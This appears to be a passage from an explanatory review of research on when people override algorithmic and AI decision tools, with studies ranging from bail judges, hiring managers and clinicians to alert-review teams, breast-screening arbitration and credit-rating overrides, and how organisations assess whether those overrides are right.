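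This reply does not settle the question about overrides, because a prediction that is an estimate on paper can still control what staff do if their jobs depend on matching it. If STAT's account is right, a low override rate at naviHealth would mostly show that staff were held to a target. The lengths of stay would also be misleading. Patients would leave close to the predicted day whether or not they had recovered, so the predictions would look accurate.

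### The operator's own preferences

Participants in a large European Commission experiment had no such target, and they ignored their AI tool much of the time. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied whether human oversight prevents discrimination. They recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023.

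To get applicants whose performance they could measure, the researchers asked 528 members of the public to add up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for work, and to play a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. They used the results to train two kinds of AI tool. The "generic" tool used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score, and it favoured men strongly and Germans less strongly. The "fair" tool left out gender and nationality.

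Each professional then chose between two applicants 12 times. Of the professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair tool and 477 had the generic tool. The tools graded each applicant and showed how each characteristic affected the grade. The researchers told participants whether their tool used gender and nationality, and warned those with the generic tool that relying on it could lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if an applicant they chose did well at the sums or repaid more of the loan.

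Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair tool than the discriminatory one, so the warning made no detectable difference. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the tool. They saw the same six characteristics that the generic tool used, so they couldn't have been relying on extra facts about the applicants.

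The tools still affected who got chosen. Without AI, participants tended to favour women and Germans. With the generic tool, they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair tool removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. These effects are compatible with the low rate of agreement, because changing only a few choices in a hundred can bias the overall result if the changes all go in the same direction. A high override rate therefore does not prove that oversight is working.

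Participants had stated their preferences before making any choices, and these preferences predicted whom they picked. The effect was equally strong with the fair tool, the generic tool and no tool. Some rejections of the fair tool's advice therefore reflected a preference for, say, German applicants. A developer who trained a model on those rejections could reintroduce the bias that the fair tool's designers had removed.

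The researchers conclude that the professionals showed "algorithm aversion", an unwillingness to take advice from software, rather than automation bias. This finding may not apply to a real bank, where managers can see who overrides the system and the choices involve more than a few euros. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they did not express a willingness to challenge its guidelines. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, add that overseers often go along with an AI's biases when these match the organisation's norms. Interviews with 13 volunteers are weak evidence for this, but the nH Predict documents also suggest it.

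### How design and coaching change the response

An employer can also push staff to follow advice because the advice is good. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of AI Consult, a tool built on an OpenAI model and used by Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. The tool checks a clinician's notes during the visit and responds with green, yellow or red. A red response opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge, but they can leave their plan unchanged. The study covered 39,849 visits. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, could see the responses, while the tool ran silently for the others.

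Penda tracked how many visits ended with a red response still in place. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups. Clinicians in the silent group could not have overridden anything, so the similar rate in the other group suggests that many of its apparent overrides weren't decisions. Slow software delayed the responses, and red alerts were not reliably visible in the early weeks.

Penda made the tool faster, coached clinicians and told them how they ranked against their colleagues. The rate of unresolved alerts fell to 20% among clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% among the others. These changes overlapped, so the study can't separate the effect of coaching from that of faster software. Towards the end, the clinicians who had left the most alerts unresolved began leaving more unresolved again, and the researchers suggest that they may have been generally disengaged.

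Clinicians also learned to avoid the alerts. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group that could see the responses, and stayed at 45–50% in the group that could not. This change in clinicians' behavior would appear in a log only as fewer alerts to override.

Outside physicians who reviewed a sample of visits found treatment errors in 68.1% of visits that ended with a red response on treatment and 33.6% of those that ended with a green one. For the choice of diagnostic tests, the error rates were about the same (29.4% for red and 30.7% for green), so pushing clinicians to resolve red alerts seems easier to defend for treatments than for tests. Overall, clinicians who could see the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

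*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial of the same tool with 103 clinicians, which found no significant difference in how often treatment failed. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and found that clinicians had followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. More than half of these responses would fit neither option in a log that offered only "accept" and "reject".

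### How experience changes oversight

As people gain experience with coding agents, they more often let the agent act without approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people used its agent Claude Code between late 2025 and early 2026. By default, the user must approve each action before the agent takes it. Newer users switched on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

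Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That fits both trends, but people who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually heavy users and may have worked differently from the start.

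This shift changes what the log contains. If a task takes 30 actions, a user who approves each one leaves 30 recorded decisions. A user with automatic approval may leave one interruption or none, and the other actions count as acceptances that nobody consciously made. The agent's most experienced users may therefore contribute the fewest explicit judgements.

Interruptions are also hard to interpret. In a sample of 500,000, users stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections 32% of the time, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much 17% of the time. In another 19%, they had enough help already, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task, none of which implies that the agent made a mistake. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these categories, and privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from checking the underlying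 sessions by hand.

Anthropic also looked at customers who build their own agents on its models. People were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If agents make more mistakes on complex tasks, people are supervising them less closely where errors are more common, so a low override rate on those tasks is weak evidence that the work is sound.

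## How often the override is right

A judge who jails a defendant against the advice of a risk tool never finds out whether the tool was right. Someone in jail can't skip a court date or commit a burglary, so the case ends without misconduct whether or not the tool was right. A judge who instead releases a defendant whom the tool recommended detaining usually finds out before the trial.

This is the problem of *selective labels*, where the outcome is observed only when the decision goes one way. Banks never see whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid, and employers never see how the people they rejected would have performed. Let *M* be 1 if a defendant would commit misconduct when free and 0 if not, and let *D* be 1 if the judge releases them and 0 if not. Court records contain only the product *D* × *M*, which is 0 both for a released defendant who behaved and for a jailed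 one who would have fled.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) shows how much missing outcomes can obscure whether overrides are right. The study covers 37,855 bail cases from a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States between 2016 and 2020. A points-based tool recommended release in about 84% of them. Judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They released 54% of the defendants whom the tool recommended detaining and jailed 12% of those whom it recommended releasing. Because the tool recommended release far more often, slightly more than half of the overrides put someone in jail, and there is no record of how those defendants would have behaved if released. The researchers tested two extreme assumptions, that every jailed defendant would have behaved or that every one would have offended. Depending on the assumption, from 0% to 98% of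 the judges did worse than the tool.

Released defendants are a poor guide to how jailed defendants with similar records would have behaved. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that judges probably act on information that the data lack. Suppose two defendants have identical records and the judge jails the one who has been making threats. The other goes free and behaves well, which makes the tool's advice to release both look safer than it was.

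Decisions can also change outcomes. A doctor who overrides a drug interaction warning and then orders extra blood tests may prevent the harm that the warning predicted, so the patient does well even though the warning was correct.

Researchers get round these problems by asking experts, comparing lenient and strict decision makers, taking advantage of unplanned events, and running randomised trials. Each method relies on its own assumptions.

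### Asking experts to judge

Expert reviewers can read the file and decide whether the override was reasonable at the time, without needing the missing outcome. This works if they apply the right standard, if the file contains what the operator knew, and if they can ignore how the case turned out.

Most of the evidence on whether overrides are right concerns rule-based medication alerts. Across the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, experts judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Much of the variation comes from the type of alert. In a hospital study by Nanji and colleagues, reviewers judged 98% of overrides appropriate for duplicate-drug alerts, 96.5% for drug-allergy alerts, and 62% for drug-interaction alerts.

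In an intensive care study by Wong and colleagues, also in the review, doctors overrode 97.1% of alerts about drugs and kidney function, and reviewers approved 87.5% of those overrides. Doctors overrode only 2.3% of alerts about drugs unsuitable for older patients, and reviewers approved 14.3% of those overrides. The share of justified overrides depends at least as much on the alert as on the doctor. Even a doctor who never reads an alert will mostly be right to override it if it is nearly always irrelevant, while the few who dismiss an alert that is nearly always worth following are mostly making a mistake. The share can therefore rise because the alerts have got worse.

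The approval rate also depends on the reviewers' standard. Two of the studies covered drug interaction alerts in outpatient care from 2009 to 2011. Nanji and colleagues' reviewers approved 12% of the overrides, while those in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* approved 68.2%. The samples differed, since the second study took eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode most often. But its alerts had already been screened to remove unimportant warnings, which should have left fewer good reasons to override. Different criteria probably explain part of the gap. Reviewers within each study agreed closely (0.89 and 0.84, where 1 is perfect), far more than in the Seoul emergency department, so they can evidently agree with each other while applying a standard that a different group would reject.

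Some evidence suggests that judgements about whether an override was appropriate track real harm. Five of the 23 studies checked for drug injuries, and all five found that inappropriate overrides were associated with more of them.

### Comparing lenient and strict judges

In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, judges work shifts, and the case goes to whoever is on duty. Defendants who arrive at the same time and place therefore get a lenient or a strict judge more or less by chance. Lenient judges release people whom strict judges would have jailed, and those cases supply some of the outcomes that are missing when defendants are jailed.

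In an invented example, a judge releases 80% of her defendants, and 20% of those she releases commit misconduct. To compare her with the tool, the researchers take the 80% of all defendants with the lowest risk scores, whom the tool would release if it matched her rate. Strict judges release 85% of this group, and 15% of those released commit misconduct. Lenient judges release 95% of it, and 17% of those released commit misconduct. Misconduct rises by 2 percentage points for every 10-point increase in the release rate, so if the whole group were released, as the tool would do, about 18% would commit misconduct. The judge's 20% is worse, even though she jailed as many people as the tool would have.

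Holding the release rate fixed matters because a judge may override a tool simply because they believe fewer people should be in jail. That is a difference in values, so the method counts only choosing the wrong people as a mistake.

By this measure, 90% of the 62 judges did worse than the tool. Their discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 15%. Nearly 70% made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% beat the tool on both accuracy and fairness.

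The calculation assumes that case assignment is close to random, which the researchers checked against the defendants' recorded characteristics. It also assumes that the trend among judges continues up to a release rate of 100%. Many judges already release nearly everyone with a low score, so this requires little extrapolation, and other ways of extrapolating gave similar results. The assumption most open to dispute is that judges care only about misconduct before trial. The law in that city allows them no other aim, and the result held when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent crimes. The same comparison would be much harder to defend in sentencing, where judges may legally weigh several aims.

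The judges also had little chance to learn anything beyond the tool's inputs. They generally decided from a written report before speaking to the defendant, and hearings usually lasted less than five minutes. The report did contain some facts that the tool didn't use, such as homelessness or signs of mental illness. A judge who questioned defendants at length might do better than these did.

### Managers who overrule a hiring test

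Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, reached a similar conclusion about recruiters. They studied 15 firms that hire for low-skilled service work, comparable to data entry or call centres. An online questionnaire graded applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they preferred. The researchers measured the quality of a hire mainly by how long the person stayed, because half of all employees left within about 99 days, many of them after weeks of paid training.

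Introducing the test lengthened job tenure by about 25%. The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red one while a yellow or green one went unhired. The 445 managers made about a fifth of the exceptions they could have made, and some made far more than others.

Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher was associated with worker tenures 6–7% shorter. If managers had made exceptions only when they spotted something the test missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired workers who stayed longer.

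One weakness of this comparison is that the researchers could see who was hired but not who received an offer. If the green applicants all took better jobs elsewhere, a manager who hired a yellow one would appear to have overruled the test. To limit this problem, the researchers looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, and the result held.

Some of the missing outcomes were observable because managers sometimes passed over an applicant and then hired them in a later month. Green applicants whom managers had first passed over stayed about 14% longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them. They stayed only about 4% longer than yellow applicants hired ahead of them, a difference that could be due to chance. The comparison is valid only if waiting for the job was unrelated to how good the applicant was.

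In the firms that recorded output per hour, which made only about a quarter of the hires, there was no sign that managers had accepted shorter tenures in exchange for faster workers. These managers were recruiters who generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to discover their own mistakes. The researchers warn that a manager's judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs with complex tasks.

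### Wrong scores in child welfare

An accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a natural experiment by changing what some call workers saw. The workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016 a tool has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from county records. If the predicted risk that a child will have to leave home is high enough, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip it.

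For a time, a software fault filled some inputs with false zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and examined 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool was introduced.

Workers caught many of the errors. They investigated 66% of all cases that the screen labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label. The difference was larger when the displayed score was too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest.

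A corrected score is still only the tool's estimate, so the researchers also looked at whether a social worker opened a case and provided services after the investigation. Among investigated families in the same band of displayed scores, more than half of those with an underestimated score received services, compared with 15% of the others. This is better evidence that the call workers were right, but it reflects another official's decision, not whether a child came to harm. The problem of selective labels also remains, because nobody visited the families whose calls the workers screened out.

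These workers probably did so much better than the judges and recruiters largely because of the kind of error they faced. The fault corrupted the tool's inputs, but the workers could still look up the correct records and had heard the call itself. A false zero could appear only for a family that had something in its records, so a single search could reveal the mistake. The county is therefore a favourable test of human oversight. If the tool had received the right inputs and weighed them badly, the workers would have had no correct version to look up. They had also learned to screen calls before the tool existed, and the researchers ask whether people who start later would do as well.

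Even here, workers mostly corrected scores that were too low. When the displayed score was too high, they adjusted noticeably only in the top band. Most wrong scores were also close to the correct ones, so some calls wrongly labeled for mandatory investigation may have deserved one anyway.

### Randomised trials

A trial can test whether people decide better with a tool than without it. Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, describe a method for comparing a person alone, a person with AI and AI alone. For each case, they randomise whether the decision maker sees the AI's recommendation. The method assumes that the recommendation affects the outcome only through the person's decision. In their trial of a pretrial risk tool, the recommendations did not make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate.

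That result doesn't show which overrides were wrong. Judges may have ignored good advice, or followed and rejected it about equally often, so that the errors cancelled out. The advice may also have changed how lenient they were without helping them tell defendants apart. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright) provides evidence that recommendations can work this way. It uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge, which fits the evidence on blame in the previous section.

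### Testing for information the model lacks

Operators can be less accurate than a model and still have information the model lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for this. The test pairs cases with identical model inputs, swaps the human decisions within each pair, and checks whether the number of errors rises. If people know nothing beyond those inputs, the swaps shouldn't tend to increase errors.

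In the invented example below, a doctor decides whether to admit pairs of patients who have the same score.

| Pair | Decisions | What the patients needed | Errors before swap | Errors after swap |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| A | Admit, send home | Hospital, home | 0 | 2 |
| B | Admit, admit | Hospital, home | 1 | 1 |
| C | Admit, send home | Home, home | 1 | 1 |
| D | Admit, send home | Home, hospital | 2 | 0 |

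Only pairs like A, where the doctor picked the right patient, and D, where the doctor picked the wrong one, are informative. In pairs like B and C, the swap doesn't change the number of errors. A doctor with no extra information would produce pairs like A and D equally often. If a hospital finds ten informative pairs and nine are like A, the doctor probably has extra information, because chance alone would produce nine or more only about 1% of the time.

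This tests whether the decision and the outcome are independent given the model's inputs. If they are not, the decision contains information about the outcome that no model could extract from those inputs.

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. A standard score estimates the risk to such patients from nine characteristics, including blood pressure and haemoglobin. Doctors admitted 86% of the patients, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time, but would have missed slightly more serious cases (2%, against the doctors' 1%).

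The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine characteristics. Swapping the doctors' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in 2. A result this lopsided would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand. The doctors admitted too many people, but when they treated two patients with the same score differently, they nearly always chose correctly. They may, for instance, have asked about blood thinners, which make bleeding worse but aren't included in the score.

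The test can mislead when decisions affect outcomes. The researchers counted urgent treatment in hospital as a sign that the patient had needed admission. If doctors treat some patients only because they are already in a bed, admission and "need" would be correlated even if the doctors had no insight into who needed admission. This risk is reduced because a separate specialist usually decides on the treatment, and because the data include patients who went home and returned within 30 days. The test also needs many near-identical cases, which are hard to find when a model uses thousands of inputs.

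These doctors were making admission decisions, not formally overriding the score, but an organisation could run the same test on overrides. Alur and colleagues note that cases can be paired by the model's prediction instead of by its inputs. A positive result would be a reason to find out what operators know and give that information to the system, or to combine the two judgements. It would not show that operators should make the final decision, since the emergency doctors passed the test and still made more errors than a simple cut-off.

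### Evidence on newer systems

The tools in these studies are old and mostly simple. Studies of current AI rarely examine overrides. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, a 2026 review, covers 50 studies. Only four of them reported how often clinicians overrode the system, and the rates ranged from 12% to 38%.

Experiments with stored images give some evidence about who is right when clinicians and AI disagree. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, from October 2026, reports 1,300 assessments in which clinicians diagnosed an image, saw an AI system's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. Their first diagnosis differed from the system's in 499 assessments. They switched to the system's answer in 395 of these, and 95.9% of those final diagnoses were correct. They rejected it in the other 104, and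 31.7% of those final diagnoses were correct.

More experienced doctors did better. Senior residents were right in 14 of their 30 rejections and professors in 11 of 26, while junior residents were right in only 8 of 48. The advice may also have been wrong in some of the cases the juniors got wrong, but their record is still poor.

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, a 2025 trial using videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition that can lead to cancer, found that examiners disregarded correct AI guidance in 15.95% of decisions. The paper suggests that if AI systems become more accurate than the best specialists, the need for human scrutiny of their decisions may have to be reconsidered. That goes further than such experiments can support, because a clinician looking at a stored image can't ask the patient a question or check an old letter, and that sort of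 knowledge made overrides useful in Allegheny County.

### When overrides help

Some of the disagreement between these studies comes down to arithmetic. With the previous section's error rate *e* and override probabilities *h* (for wrong outputs) and *f* (for correct ones), the share of overrides that are justified is

*eh* / [*eh* + (1 − *e*)*f*].

If an operator overrides 60% of wrong outputs and 5% of correct ones, and the system is wrong 20% of the time, 75% of the overrides are justified. If the system improves until it is wrong 5% of the time, that share falls to 39%, and at 1% it falls to 11%, even though the operator has not become any worse. In practice the decline may be steeper, because the errors that remain in a better system are likely to be harder to spot.

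When there are only two possible answers and all mistakes are equally bad, overrides reduce errors only if *h*/*f* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. If a system is wrong 5% of the time, the operator must be more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a correct one. The required ratio is lower when missing an error is worse than overriding a correct output. If it is ten times as bad, a ratio above 1.9 is enough for the same system.

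Few people can reach a high ratio by re-examining information the system has already used. The successful overrides in these studies mostly drew on other information, such as a phone call, a correct record or an answer from the patient. But extra information helps only people who can tell which parts of it matter. Angelova and colleagues found that the best and worst judges in their study used the information available to the tool in much the same way but differed in how they used other information. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to the aggravating factors noted in the report. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for serious violence while on release. In a survey, they attached more importance to race, while the stronger judges attached more to mental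 health, drug use and money.

Frequent overriding was a warning sign among the recruiters, and Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms could limit exceptions, particularly for managers who make many, or give managers more feedback on how their hires turn out. It was not a warning sign among the judges, because the best and the worst overrode the tool at similar rates, and a cap would have restrained both. Angelova and colleagues conclude that most judges would do better to follow the tool, but a few should be free to depart from it. The data contained about 610 cases per judge, collected over more than three years, but the estimates for individual judges were generally still too imprecise to show which judges should have that freedom.

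## How organisations review disagreements

A single override can expose a fault in a system if somebody reads it, whereas researchers need hundreds of cases to judge one decision maker. One US hospital group had an alert that warned anaesthesiologists when a patient due for heart bypass surgery had not received a beta blocker, a drug that slows the heart, in the previous 24 hours. A user overrode the alert and typed that the patient "already received beta blocker". Staff opened the chart and found two doses of carvedilol, a beta blocker missing from the alert's drug list. After they added carvedilol to the list, the alert fired 97% less often.

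*Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement* (Rubins, McCoy and colleagues, 2022) describes this case and the review process behind it at Mass General Brigham in Boston and Vanderbilt in Nashville. Users at the two groups left 623,270 override comments over a period the paper gives as 30 months, although its dates, January 2019 to June 2022, span 41. They could also click a smiling, neutral or frowning face on any alert and explain why, which they did 2,639 times.

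### From comment to repair

Every night a program collects the previous day's override comments, highlights those that sound annoyed and emails them to a small team. In Boston the team has two physicians, four application coordinators and two data scientists. They read the comments each working day, open patients' charts when necessary and test the alert's logic. If they find a fault, they correct the alert.

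| Step | Who decides | How a case can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Whoever designs the alert and its comment box | The user clicks a frowning face and leaves no comment |
| Group by rule or model version | Data analysts | Complaints about an old version hide a fault in the new one |
| Rank | A word list, then the analysts | A polite comment about a serious fault gets no highlight |
| Adjudicate | Clinicians on the team, with outside specialists if needed | The chart lacks a fact that the user knew |
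| Repair | Alert builders, or hospital leaders if the alert may have to go | Nobody is responsible for the alert |
| Reply | The reviewer | The user never hears about the repair and may stop commenting |

Many cases are never investigated because users don't explain their feedback. Boston users clicked a face icon 6,028 times but gave an explanation only 2,033 times. The team did not investigate the rest because a frown alone doesn't identify a problem. Neither group had equivalent feedback tools for medication warnings or predictive models, so the study covers only conventional alerts with fixed rules.

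Some comments never reach the person they are meant for. When an alert warned that a patient due for an MRI had a metal implant, clinicians sometimes typed "implant is MRI compatible" or "please discuss with patient". The MRI staff never saw these comments, and the review team didn't see them until the next day.

The delay matters when a faulty alert is firing for many patients. One group accidentally released a test version of an anaesthesia alert that fired for every adult patient. Complaints sent through the feedback faces reach the team immediately, and the first arrived within minutes of clinics opening. The team fixed the alert within four hours, but by then it had appeared in 2,042 patient encounters. The nightly collection of override comments would not have revealed the problem until the following day.

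The team tries to answer everyone who uses the faces to comment. It contacts people who leave override comments only when it needs more information or wants to explain the alert, so a user whose override leads to a repair may never find out about it.

### Override comments as fault reports

The highlighting comes from an earlier study at the Boston group, then called Partners HealthCare. A student researcher reading overrides noticed some angry comments, and several of the alerts that prompted them turned out to be broken. In *Cranky comments* (2019), Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues tested whether comments could reveal such faults systematically.

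Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 alert rules fired at least once. The researchers examined the 120 that had received at least 10 override comments. They randomly sampled up to 50 comments per rule, for a total of 4,868 out of 36,369. One of the researchers, Aaron, compared the sampled comments with the patients' charts and the rules' logic. A rule counted as broken if at least one alert had fired contrary to its stated logic. It counted as improvable if it worked as written but ignored an important fact in the chart. A second researcher checked each classification, and the two settled disagreements by discussion.

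Of the 120 rules examined, 62 were broken, 13 could be improved and 45 had no fault. The broken and improvable rules, counted together as malfunctioning, made up 62.5% of those examined and 26.6% of all 282. The second figure is a minimum, because nobody examined the 162 rules with fewer than 10 comments. The standard was strict, since a rule that fired wrongly even once was classed as broken, even if it usually worked.

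One broken rule warned about low potassium in patients taking digoxin, a heart drug. It also fired when the laboratory had entered a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed", which means the blood sample was damaged. Correcting this cut the alert from 977 firings a week to 474. Another rule, much like the surgical alert described above, recommended a beta blocker for patients already taking carvedilol, itself a beta blocker. One user responded to the alert with "you are stupid". A third rule called for blood tests in patients taking ciclosporin, including those who used it only as eye drops and did not need the tests. Correcting this rule made no significant difference to how often it fired.

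The researchers then tried three ways of deciding which rules to investigate first:

- They divided the number of comments on each rule by the number of times it had fired.
- They calculated the share of a rule's comments that contained words or punctuation suggesting annoyance.
- They trained a simple classifier, which learned from hand-labelled comments which words suggested a problem worth investigating, and calculated the share of comments it flagged.

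The table shows how many malfunctioning rules are near the top of each list. The last column shows the chance that a randomly chosen malfunctioning rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one.

| Ranking | In top 10 | In top 20 | In top 30 | Chance of correct order |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Comments per firing | 5 | 8 | 14 | 0.487 |
| Annoyed words | 8 | 16 | 24 | 0.723 |
| Classifier | 9 | 17 | 26 | 0.738 |
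| Random order, on average | 6.3 | 12.5 | 18.8 | 0.5 |

Ranking alerts by comments per firing was no better than chance overall, and worse than chance at the top of the list, where a reviewer would start. This is probably because clinicians also use the comment box to record legitimate exceptions, so a sound rule with many exceptions attracts many comments. When Rubins and colleagues classified 200 pieces of feedback, the largest category (22%) described a clinical exception or other reason for overriding, and only 19% reported an alert that had fired inappropriately.

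The classifier was barely better than the word list and took far more work, because someone had to label 10 comments from each rule. The hospital group chose not to use it. The average comment was only 25 characters long, so staff could read every comment daily, with the annoyed ones highlighted. The results may somewhat overstate how well both methods work, because the researchers built the word list from comments in their own system, and the person who labelled comments for the classifier later judged which rules were broken.

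Other organisations may have few useful override comments to review. At the two Saudi hospitals in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, staff entered free text for less than 0.5% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as a single letter. Reviewers also can't use override comments to find alerts that should have appeared but didn't. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) found these failures particularly difficult to detect.

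### Starting from the number of overrides

*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes a review of pop-up alerts at Mayo Clinic that started with override counts. In the first six months of 2023, 11 of about 1,500 alerts accounted for nearly half of all overrides. The researchers then showed the most overridden alerts to a panel of more than thirty clinicians, managers and technical staff, and asked why each alert existed and why people overrode it.

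Eight of the alerts had steady override counts. The panel attributed three to poor design, one to overlapping work by different staff and four to regulatory requirements. A reminder to check patients' home medications, for instance, fired when physicians opened the list before pharmacists had finished with it, and users overrode it 99% of the time. The panel could suggest a better design for that reminder, but alerts that regulators require are harder to remove, however often nurses override them.

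Another alert appeared when a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection. Overrides of it rose sharply in April 2023, and the panel did not know the alert well enough to explain why. Technical staff found no error in its logic. Interviews showed that the hospital had just ended universal masking, and that the alert had been designed for infection control administrators. Bedside nurses were now seeing it and considered it outside their job. The researchers recommended showing it only to the administrators, but they do not report how many overrides followed.

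Reading comments for broken logic would probably have missed this problem, since the alert was working as written. Many of the Boston faults affected only some of a rule's firings, so counting overrides would probably have missed them. The Mayo team also found that it was often unclear who on the clinical side was responsible for an alert after it went live.

### Arbitration in breast screening

Hospital alert teams mostly look for faults after the patient has left, but in breast screening, reviewing a disagreement can decide what happens to the patient. In the UK, two readers examine each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and decide whether to recall the woman for more tests. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, where another reader or a group of readers makes the final decision. Some centres also arbitrate when both readers want a recall.

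*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when AI replaces the second reader. The study used old images from 45,602 women at two London centres, so the decisions did not affect anyone's care. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated 8,732 cases. The researchers already knew which women had later developed cancer, up to and including the next screening about three years on.

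| Result | One reader and AI, before arbitration | After | Two readers, before arbitration | After |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cancers found at that screening: recalled | 99.1% | 92.3% | 100% | 92.6% |
| Cancers found between screenings: recalled | 32.4% | 8.8% | 15.4% | 5.9% |
| Cancers found at the next screening: recalled | 34.0% | 8.1% | 12.8% | 5.5% |
| Women without cancer: not recalled | 88.2% | 96.8% | 91.3% | 96.5% |

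The AI flagged many cancers years before doctors diagnosed them, but arbitration removed most of that advantage. The arbiters overruled 2,307 of the AI's 3,124 false alarms. They also overruled 93 correct recalls, about one for every 25 false alarms. The original screening had also missed 80 of those 93 cancers.

Not all of the 93 decisions to overrule the AI were clear mistakes. The researchers knew the cancer's location in 84 of these cases, and in 36 of them the AI had marked the wrong place. An arbiter who saw nothing suspicious in the marked area was right about that area. In another 24 cases the AI had marked only the cancer. Earlier mammograms were available for 75.3% of the 93 cancers, compared with 50.5% of arbitrated cases in the AI group. The arbiters may have dismissed some cancers because the breast looked unchanged, or because they knew that the AI did not compare images over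 time.

Using AI also moved work from reading to arbitration. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158. The researchers still estimate that total reading time there would fall by 36%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as an ordinary reading.

de Vries, Lip and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, report on live use in Aberdeen in 2023. Two people read each mammogram as usual, without seeing the AI's opinion. If they did not recall the woman but the AI would have, one or more further readers looked again. This happened for 1,345 of 10,889 women. The reviewers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, four of which had already been through arbitration once.

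The reviewers dismissed the other 1,290 flags, most often because the breast looked unchanged since an earlier mammogram (53.6%) or the marked area looked benign (30.2%). They spent 30 seconds or less on 63% of all reviews. Nobody yet knows how many of the dismissed flags were early cancers, because three years of follow-up data are not available. The London results suggest that some may have been.

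### Overrides of credit ratings

EU law requires banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they need to follow up on overrides. These banks give each borrower a grade that reflects the chance of default, and staff can override the model's grade. Under Article 172(3) of the Capital Requirements Regulation, *Regulation (EU) No 575/2013 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2013), a bank must document when staff may override a grade or the information behind it, who approves overrides, and each override. It must then analyse how the loans whose grades were overridden performed, including separately for each person responsible.

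In a question to the European Banking Authority (EBA), a bank described one way to review overrides, which is to compare the actual default rate with the rates predicted before and after the override. Suppose a model gives 200 companies a 4% chance of default, and analysts move them all to a grade with a 1% chance. The model predicts eight defaults and the analysts predict two. If five companies default, the analysts were right that these borrowers were safer than the model predicted, but they overestimated how much safer.

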